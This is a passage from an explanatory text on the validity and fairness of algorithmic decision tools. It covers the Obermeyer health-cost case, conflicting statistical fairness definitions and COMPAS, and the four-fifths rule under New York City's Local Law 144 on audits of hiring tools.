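The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that used the illnesses patients actually turned out to have, not from retraining the algorithm on a better label. The researchers also trained new models to predict three different labels. With total cost as the label, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. The share was 21.0% with avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% with the number of active chronic conditions. Using a closer measure of need therefore nearly doubled the Black share, a large effect but much smaller than the simulated one.

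### Which tests would have caught it?

| Test | Result for the cost-based score | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The same claims would presumably give the same score | No |
| Face | Sick people cost more, so the scores look sensible | No |
| Content | Cost depends on access to care as well as on illness | Yes, before anyone collected data |
| Convergent | Costs and illness rise together overall | Only if someone compared the groups |
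| Discriminant | Equally ill patients have different costs, depending on race | Yes, if illness was held constant |
| Predictive | Patients with equal scores are not equally ill | Yes |
| Hypothesis | Black patients have 1.9 chronic conditions on average and White patients 1.2, but their average score percentiles are 52 and 50 | It should have raised suspicion |
| Consequential | Healthier patients get places ahead of sicker ones | Yes, but only after the harm had begun |

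Content validity is the easiest of these tests to apply, because it only requires someone to ask what besides illness affects a patient's bill. Most of the industry apparently did not ask, or did not think the answer mattered. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Comparing the ten with one another would not have helped either, since tools built on the same proxy tend to agree.

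The test of predictive validity is the most convincing because it measures how large the problem is. It requires suitable health records, which the manufacturer evidently had. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company, it repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result.

Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. The impact ratio for White patients was therefore about 0.63, and an auditor who mechanically applied the four-fifths rule would have reported adverse impact against the wrong group. Jacobs and Wallach treat Black patients' low share of the programme as a warning sign in itself, given how much worse Black Americans' health is on average. That slightly overstates the test's value, because the share looks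 low only to someone who already knows how ill the patients are.

Measurement is still worthwhile, since it was needed to find the fault and went a long way towards fixing it. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. Doctors' judgement did much less, although doctors had the final say over most enrolments. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the programme had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

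Checking a label doesn't need an enormous dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same case, tested a tool for finding distorted labels using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available. It reported that this sample was enough to identify the least biased of the three outcomes. However, the tool can only compare recorded labels.

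### How much validation can settle

No metric fully passes all seven tests. Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is "always a matter of degree" and has to be supported with argument. Healthcare cost, for example, is related to need, but it might be good enough for forecasting a hospital's budget and still be a bad way to choose between two patients. A KPI with a threshold can't show these degrees of validity, because the organisation needs a pass or fail result.

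Validation can also be circular. Researchers test a new metric's convergent validity by comparing it with an already validated one, but for many social values no such metric exists. If they use an unvalidated metric instead, agreement does not show that either one measures the intended value, because two bad measures can also agree.

Theorists also disagree about whether consequences belong on the list. The psychologist Samuel Messick included them, arguing in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that the traditional division into content, criterion and construct validity was incomplete because it ignored the values implied by a score's meaning and the social effects of using the score. On this view, one can't fully judge a test's validity without asking what people do with the results.

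*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. It would be wrong for an insurer to use thermometer readings to cancel sick people's policies, but the thermometer would still be a valid measure of temperature.

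Borsboom's definition separates the complaint that a number is wrong from the complaint that it shouldn't be used in a particular way. The two call for different remedies, and a company can deflect criticism by confusing them. But the definition fits social values awkwardly. McCullough (2017) explains in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* that nothing can measure an attribute that doesn't exist. It's unclear whether fairness exists in the way temperature does, because people reasonably disagree about what it is. The definition also seems too lenient toward the health-cost score. Need exists, and greater need does cause higher costs, so the score meets both conditions if they are read literally. A defender of the definition would have to say that the effect of access is a separate defect.

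This dispute makes little difference to what an auditor should do, since she has reason to examine a tool's consequences whether or not they count as part of validity. But it does affect what "validated" means in a vendor's brochure. A vendor who uses Borsboom's definition of validity can honestly call its tool validated without having checked what happened to the people it scored.

### When the people who write the labels disagree

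In the health-cost case, everyone could agree afterwards that chronic conditions measured need better than costs did. Some labels have no better alternative. For example, companies that train software to detect abusive comments usually pay several people to judge each comment, then treat the majority's answer as the ground truth.

Suppose five annotators label 100 comments. They all agree on 60 and split three to two on the other 40. A model that matches the majority every time is 100% accurate, but its average agreement with the individual annotators is only 84%, because it agrees with all five on 60 comments and with three of the five on the rest. If the same two annotators are outvoted each time, the model agrees with them on just 60% of the comments, and they may be the only two who belong to the group the comments are about. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect any of this disagreement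 because it is calculated against the majority label alone.

When annotators disagree, the cause may be bad instructions rather than different values. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) cites a review of twenty years of research in which people rated computer-generated text. The researchers often gave annotators vague instructions, and some didn't define the quality they wanted rated. Clearer instructions would remove some of that disagreement, but they can also remove legitimate disagreement over values by telling annotators which side to take.

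Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and usually defend this by showing that the models' ratings correlate with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this tests convergent validity (whether two measures agree) against human ratings that nobody has validated. They also report evidence that the correlation can look artificially high when the human raters were uncertain. Developers could publish the split votes next to the accuracy figure, as with the neutral answers about inclusive public spaces.

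### Two legal meanings of accuracy

European law uses "accuracy" in two senses. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, it is a property of the information an organisation holds about a person. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. If a hospital wrongly records that a patient doesn't have diabetes, her data are inaccurate even if the other 99.9% of its records are right.

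Statistical accuracy measures how often a system's outputs match the labels. A system that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about a particular person, and that error alone doesn't entitle her to a correction. She has a stronger legal claim if the organisation records the prediction as a fact, for example by writing "fraudster" instead of "flagged for review".

Neither meaning of accuracy covers the fault in the health-cost algorithm. Its cost predictions were statistically accurate for both groups, and if a European hospital had used it, every bill in the data could have been accurate under the GDPR.

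In Article 15 of the EU AI Act, "accuracy" has its statistical meaning. The article applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring. Providers, meaning the companies that develop these systems or put their name on them, must design the systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the system's instructions, they must also declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used to establish it. Article 15 doesn't set a minimum or choose a metric, and instead has the European Commission encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

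Having to name the metric is useful because a buyer who reads "98% accuracy, measured as the share of correct decisions" can at least ask how common fraud is. But a provider could declare high accuracy in predicting cost and sell the product as a measure of need. The word "appropriate" gives a regulator some grounds to object, although Article 15 doesn't explicitly require the provider to show that the labels represent what it says the product measures.

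### How well existing measures do

Researchers have recently begun checking whether measures of AI ethics pass tests like these, and many don't. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers published up to early 2024. Nearly half were about fairness, and most assessed a model or its outputs in isolation. Only 26.9% came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Most seriously, the paper found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. This means the link between a better score and a better outcome for people is mostly an assumption, though the measures may still be useful.

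*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a different work with nearly the same title, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Most test abilities such as reasoning, so the results aren't specific to ethics. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead would appear again in a second run.

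Both reviews examined what researchers wrote about their measures, whereas *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested the measures themselves by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models similarly (convergent validity), and their rankings should be less similar to those of a reasoning benchmark (discriminant validity). The bias benchmarks often lacked convergent validity. A benchmark's results for gender bias were closer to its own results for racial bias than to another benchmark's results for gender bias, so the results seemed to depend more on the benchmark's design than on the kind of bias it was meant to detect.

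One popular benchmark, BBQ, also did badly on the second test. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might say John, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, and according to Desai and colleagues it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Another benchmark asks models to guess from details such as race and gender whether someone earns more than $50,000, and measures the gap between groups. A model may score worse on it because it knows more about income inequality.

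Desai and colleagues caution that their method can't distinguish bad benchmark design from the possibility that bias is several different things, in which case two good benchmarks could disagree. Some benchmarks also passed. Tests of whether a model refuses harmless requests came out clearly distinct from tests of whether it refuses harmful ones, as their designers intended.

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) asked which model is the least biased, as a buyer would. They ran ten tests for gender stereotypes about occupations on ten leading models. Eight tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The other two tests, one of them BBQ, found almost no bias because the models nearly always gave the neutral answer.

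Noise could explain the disagreement, since the leading models are similar and each test used only 12 to 40 questions. To check, Guey and colleagues added six weaker models. Several tests then became more reliable, as expected with bigger differences between models, but they still didn't agree with one another. This suggests they measure different things under the same name. The study was too small to rule out weak agreement. One of the ten tests was the researchers' own, but removing it made no difference.

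Despite these results, a bias audit that uses a single test can still help an employer find out whether a model shows a particular kind of bias, provided the report specifies which kind. But an employer who picks the model with the best bias score might well have picked a different one if the vendor had used another test.

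## Fairness: statistical definitions that cannot all hold

Several popular definitions of a fair decision conflict mathematically, so no useful tool can satisfy them all when the groups it judges are qualified at different rates. Better test design might make rankings of language models agree more closely, but it cannot remove this conflict.

### Six definitions

In the formulas below, G is a person's group, S is 1 if the system selects the person and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is 1 if the person is qualified and 0 if not. So P(S=1 | Y=1, G=a) is the probability that the system selects a qualified member of group a.

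Four of the definitions compare groups:

1. Demographic parity: P(S=1 | G=a) = P(S=1 | G=b). Selection rates are equal. This expresses equality of outcome, whatever the applicants' qualifications.
2. Equal opportunity: P(S=1 | Y=1, G=a) = P(S=1 | Y=1, G=b). Qualified people have the same chance in each group, which expresses the idea that jobs should be open to anyone with the ability.
3. Equalised odds: P(S=1 | Y=y, G=a) = P(S=1 | Y=y, G=b), for y = 0 and y = 1. Unqualified people must have the same chance in each group too, so neither group suffers or benefits more from the system's mistakes.
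4. Predictive parity: P(Y=1 | S=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 | S=1, G=b). A selected person is equally likely to be qualified in each group. The underlying idea is that a decision should be equally good evidence about everyone.

The second and third definitions come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which raises two objections to the first, demographic parity. An employer could satisfy demographic parity by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it picked the same percentage of each group. This can happen unintentionally if the employer has little data on the second group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the proportion of qualified people differs between the groups.

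The fifth definition, individual fairness, compares pairs of people and follows the old principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) writes this as D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where M(x) is the set of probabilities the system gives to each possible outcome for person x, D is the distance between two such sets, and d(x, y) is how different the two people are for the task. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of selection may differ by at most ten percentage points. A sharp cut-off breaks this rule because near-identical people on either side of it have chances of 0% and 100%, so the paper lets the system choose partly at random.

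Somebody has to choose the similarity metric d. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public. Jacobs and Wallach reply that similarity is as contested as fairness. Two applicants with the same exam marks, one from an expensive school and one from a failing one, are alike in their marks but very different in their schooling.

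The sixth, counterfactual fairness, requires that a person's group make no difference to her own result. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare the real decision with the one the system would have made if she had belonged to another group:

P(S(a) = s | X=x, G=a) = P(S(a′) = s | X=x, G=a)

X is everything else on record about her, and S(a′) is the decision she would have received if her group were a′. To calculate S(a′), an analyst infers the background factors that her group didn't cause, changes her group, and works out what else would change as a result.

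In their example, a car insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else, so an insurer that ignores race will overcharge them. In a simple linear model, adding race fixes this, because the insurer can then separate the preference for red cars linked to race from the preference linked to aggression. But the result is only as reliable as the assumed causal model. Lee, Floridi and Singh (2021), in *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness*, object that people typically don't understand the causes of something like loan default well enough to build such a model.

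### One tool, two groups

The 100 applicants in the earlier table of the hiring tool's errors are group A in this example. Group B has another 100 applicants, of whom only 30 are qualified. The tool has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 4 | 7 |
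| Total selected | 52 | 31 |
| Positive predictive value | 92.3% | 77.4% |

The tool satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds exactly. It fails demographic parity because its impact ratio is 31 / 52, or 0.60, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. It also fails predictive parity, which would give an employer who noticed a reason to trust its recommendations less for members of group B.

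Suppose the employer leaves the results for group A alone and tries to repair those for group B:

| Aim for group B | Qualified selected | Unqualified selected | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates as A | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 10% | 77.4% | 0.60 |
| Same predictive value as A | 24 of 30 | 2 of 70 | 2.9% | 92.3% | 0.50 |
| Same selection rate as A | 30 of 30 | 22 of 70 | 31.4% | 57.7% | 1.00 |

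Achieving predictive parity makes the impact ratio worse. The last row shows the best case for demographic parity. It assumes that the tool finds every qualified person in group B, but the employer still has to select 22 unqualified people to reach 52. Rejecting more of group A would also equalise the rates, but this "levelling down" helps nobody in group B. Even a tool that never made a mistake would select 60 people from A and 30 from B, for an impact ratio of 0.50.

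### Where the conflict comes from

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a short equation that explains the table. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, which statisticians call the base rate, and let N be the size of the group. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The tool selects p × N × (1 − FNR) qualified people and (1 − p) × N × FPR unqualified ones. Dividing the wrong selections by the right ones gives

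(1 − PPV) / PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)]

and rearranging gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A, p / (1 − p) is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. For group B, it is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. If the two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the other terms on the right-hand side are equal, so group A's false positive rate must be 3.5 times group B's. The middle row of the table shows this, with 10% for A and 2.9% for B. The only meaningful exception is a tool that never selects an unqualified person, because both false positive rates are then zero.

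### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous because of COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. American courts use the scores in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole, so being "selected" as high risk is bad for the defendant. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. In the terms used above, ProPublica had shown that COMPAS failed equalised odds, and Northpointe had shown that it satisfied predictive parity.

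Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's records on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had their numbers right. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With base rates that far apart, a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. Equalising the false positive rates without changing predictive value would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants, the share of reoffenders the tool missed, to about 70%.

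Unequal error rates matter even if they follow from an equation. Chouldechova imagines a policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who don't reoffend, the average extra punishment for Black defendants is the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the sentences differ by 12 months and the gap is 20 percentage points, Black defendants get an average of 2.4 extra months. Differences in criminal record don't fully explain the gap in false positive rates. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and severity of charge, the odds of a high-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for Black defendants who did not reoffend.

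Both sides relied on the same proxy for reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that don't lead to an arrest and includes false arrests. The number of missed crimes could be large, since police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites.

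Suppose 60% of defendants in both groups reoffended, but police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and only 65% of the white ones. The recorded rates would be 51% and 39%, as in Broward County. Because the true base rates would be equal, the equation would allow a tool to have both predictive parity and equal error rates for actual crime. A score that predicted arrest equally well for both groups would underestimate how often white defendants reoffend, much as the health-cost score underestimated how ill Black patients were. Nobody knows the real rates, so the data can't show how much of the 12-point gap is due to policing.

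### The theorem about risk scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% really are positive (qualified, say, or later rearrested), and likewise for every other score.
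- Balance for the positive class: people who really are positive have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who really are negative have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. Let m1 be the average score of people in the positive class and m0 the average score of people in the negative class. The balance conditions make m1 and m0 the same in both groups. A group with base rate p has an average score of m0 + p × (m1 − m0), and calibration requires this average to equal p. If the groups have different base rates, both can meet this requirement only if m0 is 0 and m1 is 1, which means that everyone's score is perfectly accurate.

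The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the algorithm with a panel of judges who estimate probabilities by intuition doesn't avoid the problem.

The theorem rules out fair prediction only if fairness requires all three conditions, which is a moral claim. It doesn't determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. It also treats the base rates as fixed, although better schooling or different policing could change them.

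### How large is the conflict?

The theorems concern exact equality, which no regulator demands. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that a large set of models can satisfy several of the criteria at once if they only have to hold approximately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets which suggest that the practical trade-offs are often smaller than the theorems imply. Chouldechova had earlier noticed that, in the COMPAS data, letting predictive values differ by as little as five percentage points allowed many more combinations of error rates.

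Whether a small tolerance is enough depends on the groups' base rates and the tool's error rates. In the hiring example, equal error rates left a 15-point gap in predictive value. If 51% of applicants in one group and 39% in the other were qualified, matching the COMPAS base rates, the same tool would have predictive values of 89.3% and 83.6%, less than six points apart. A weaker tool, with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 30%, would have a gap of about 11 points at those base rates.

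*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) turns this into a general bound. For a calibrated score, a weighted average of the two gaps in balance must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the score's average error. With base rates of 60% and 30% and an average error of 0.15, that minimum is 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.045. Many people would accept a gap of that size. Demographic parity is much harder to reconcile with calibration, because the groups' average scores must differ by the full difference in base rates, 0.30 here, however accurate the score is.

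So the reply is a good answer to the claim that a company can never come close to satisfying several criteria at once. It works best where groups are similar and predictions are accurate, which is also where people have the least reason to worry about unfairness. Someone still has to set another threshold, for how much inequality to tolerate.

### Does fairness require these criteria?

The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the moral premise instead. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines people who each receive a coin at random and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads if that number is above 0.5. The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do better. It is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

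In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads in exactly the proportions on their labels, each room has 10 heads out of 20, so the base rates are equal. The error rates still differ, because the labels in room B are closer to 0.5 and its coins are therefore harder to predict. The false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. The positive predictive values also differ, at 75% and 60%, as do the shares predicted to land heads, at 12 out of 20 and 10 out of 20.

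This algorithm breaks ten of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden examines and satisfies only calibration within groups. If a perfectly fair algorithm can break a criterion, fairness can't require that criterion, and the theorems no longer show that fairness is impossible.

The argument is a strong one against treating equal error rates as part of the definition of fairness, but unequal error rates can still indicate unfairness. Hedden accepts that violating a criterion may be evidence of unfairness, and that race, unlike a room, shapes people's lives and the features that an algorithm uses. *People are not coins* (2022) replies that a coin's label describes that particular coin, whereas most predictions about people rely on data about others who resemble them. Pymetrics, for example, scored applicants by their resemblance to current staff. Fairness may require a criterion for such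 predictions even if it does not require it for coins.

Calibration is also not enough by itself. In the hiring example, a tool that gave everyone in group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would judge nobody on their own abilities. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) reports that philosophers have similarly concluded that few of the listed criteria could be necessary for fairness and none is sufficient. It also questions calibration's special status, using an old puzzle about probability: each person belongs to many groups, and the rates in those groups differ.

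### Which inequalities should count?

All the group metrics leave out the reason why 60 people in group A are qualified and only 30 in group B. Lee and colleagues list five layers of inequality that could be responsible:

- natural inequality, such as a disability from birth
- socioeconomic inequality, such as parents' wealth
- inequality of talent
- differences in preference, such as saving habits
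- unequal treatment by other people, such as discrimination at school or work

Theories of equality differ on which layers an employer may allow. Formal equality of opportunity rules out only unequal treatment. John Rawls's "fair equality of opportunity" also rules out socioeconomic advantages, so that people with the same talent and ambition have the same prospects. Strict equality of outcome rules out all five layers. Luck egalitarians hold that people should bear the results of their own choices and efforts but not of their circumstances.

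Lee and colleagues match demographic parity (equal selection rates) to strict equality of outcome, whereas the survey of political philosophy discussed earlier linked it to Nozick's liberalism, which is nearly the opposite. Lee and colleagues place equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity together under Rawls, although those criteria conflict with one another, so choosing a philosophy doesn't settle the choice of metric. They acknowledge that the match with Rawls is loose. Equal true positive rates are calculated from the existing record of who is qualified, and that record may already reflect discrimination or an expensive education.

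Luck egalitarianism fits the metrics even less well. A luck egalitarian will object if few people in group B are qualified because their schools were bad, but may not object if fewer of them wanted the job and took the training. The impact ratio is 0.60 in both cases. She could try to base decisions only on features that people control, but these are hard to identify. For example, a lender can hardly ignore a borrower's income, which depends partly on effort and partly on discrimination in the job market. The economist Marc Fleurbaey, whom Lee and colleagues discuss, adds that people can be fully responsible for their choices only if they had equally good options.

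Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that makes explicit which features are taken to justify unequal outcomes. People who are equal in those features should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their morally arbitrary traits. The principle amounts to equalised odds if being qualified is the only such feature, and to demographic parity if nothing justifies unequal outcomes.

### Complaints that no comparison records

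The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, that a system treats one person worse than another, from non-comparative ones. Group metrics deal only with the first kind, so a system that treats everybody equally badly will pass all of them.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, bases a broader criticism on this. He thinks the question "Is this algorithm fair?" can mean two things. It may be about the algorithm's statistical properties, which have only a tenuous connection to what happens to people. Or it may be about the whole decision-making system, including the institution, its staff and the people it judges, in which case studying the algorithm can't answer it. On this view, looking for fairness in the algorithm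 is a category error.

He asks what would follow if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still jail people for crimes they might commit, which many legal scholars consider unjust in itself. Defendants would still struggle to understand or challenge their scores.

Journalists found that Retorio, a hiring tool that assesses video interviews, gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Narayanan argues that such a tool demeans applicants by making them perform for a machine, even if it is equally arbitrary towards every group. Employers mostly use these tools to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, rather than to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. No standard fairness definition captures this difference between jobs, because each one examines a single system.

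The best evidence for his view comes from Kentucky, where risk scores helped white defendants more than Black ones. The disparity came from how judges responded to the scores, not from the scores themselves, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed it. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, and within any one county Black and white defendants gained about equally.

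But researchers found the disparity in Kentucky by comparing how often judges released Black and white defendants, so they used a group metric and applied it to decisions instead of predictions. The case is therefore a better argument for choosing the right outcome to compare than for giving up the comparison. "Category error" also seems too strong for cases such as Amazon's résumé screener, which the company scrapped after finding that it was biased against women. Narayanan counts that case among the few that the fairness approach handled reasonably well, and he accepts metrics as diagnostics that may reveal discrimination. He objects to treating them as constraints, as if satisfying them were enough.

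He doesn't reject numbers for the larger questions either. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detaining someone. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment tool can identify people who are that dangerous. If they are right, how COMPAS distributes its errors between Black and white defendants matters less than whether courts should use such scores to detain anyone.

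## Discrimination in American hiring and the four-fifths rule

American agencies and courts have used one group metric, the impact ratio, for nearly fifty years. The four-fifths rule compares groups' selection rates, so it is a loose version of demographic parity, but failing it has never been enough to prove that an employer broke the law.

### From disparate impact to 0.8

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, sex and several other characteristics. It covers disparate treatment, such as rejecting a woman because she is a woman. It also covers disparate impact, which Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains as the disproportionate effect of neutral-looking policies on a protected group. If a warehouse requires every applicant to lift 40 kilograms when its heaviest parcel weighs 15, it will exclude more women than men.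 A rejected woman could win her case without showing that anyone meant to exclude her. The employer could defend the requirement as necessary for the job, but would struggle to do so here.

The impact ratio is used at the start of such a case to decide whether the gap between groups is large enough to need explaining. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EEOC's description of the 0.8 threshold as "merely a rule of thumb".

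A ratio can fall below 0.8 by luck, especially when few people apply, so investigators also check whether the gap is statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the comparison group, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If the procedure gave both groups the same chance, z would reach 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues count a result as adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

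| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Adverse impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 0.9 | No |
| 100 | 50% and 30% | 0.60 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 58.3% and 52.5% | 0.90 | 8.3 | No |

With ten applicants in each group, a gap of 20 points could easily be luck. With 10,000, a gap of about six points almost certainly isn't luck, but it is too small to fail the four-fifths rule. (The rates in the last row are the pooled ones for White and Black applicants at pymetrics.)

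The ratio can also mislead when selection rates are very high or very low. A tool that selects 98% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.82, even though it rejects people in the second group ten times as often. A tool that selects 1% of one group and 0.7% of another fails with a ratio of 0.70, even though the difference is three people in every thousand. A ratio below 0.8 is therefore a reasonable prompt for a closer look, but the threshold doesn't define discrimination well.

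### New York's audit law

New York City went further than the federal government by making employers calculate the ratio and publish it. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses techniques such as machine learning to score or classify people and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

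The auditor has to report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. Age and disability are not on the list. (How that list came about is partly a story about lobbying.)

Many tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Employers rarely use the median as their cut-off, so this can miss a disparity in who gets selected. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those come from one group and 5 from the other, the ratio at the cut-off is 0.33.

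Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the department's guide states that employers don't have to take any specific action because of a result. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the employer may be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination. The department doesn't enforce those laws and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

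Many people had expected that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", as early news coverage quoted by Gerchick and colleagues put it. There is no official pass mark, but some auditors and vendors have supplied their own. One audit that used only test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green, for "clear". Another auditor said that tools had "passed" various standards, including in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything.

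### How pooling hides a disparity

An auditor under Local Law 144 may combine the records of several employers that use the same tool, even if they used it to fill different types of jobs, according to the department's guide. An employer that contributed data or is using the tool for the first time can rely on the combined audit, so a new customer can publish an audit that includes no data on its own applicants.

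Combining records can make a disparity disappear. Suppose one employer uses a tool to hire warehouse workers and another uses it to fill a finance job:

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 (55%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 1.00 |

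The selection rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are statistically significant. The pooled ratio is perfect because the tool disadvantages group Y in the warehouse and group X in finance. A group Y applicant who applied only to the warehouse and was rejected does not benefit from her group's success in finance.

Pooling can also produce a disparity that no employer caused. Suppose the warehouse selects 80% of each group and the finance employer selects 30% of each, so both ratios are 1.0. If 150 people from X apply to the warehouse and 50 to finance, while Y's applicants do the reverse, the tool selects 135 of 200 people from X and 85 of 200 from Y, for a pooled ratio of 0.63. An auditor who saw only that figure would report a problem with the tool, even though the disparity arose because more of Y's applicants applied to the employer with the lower selection rate.

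### Position by position at pymetrics

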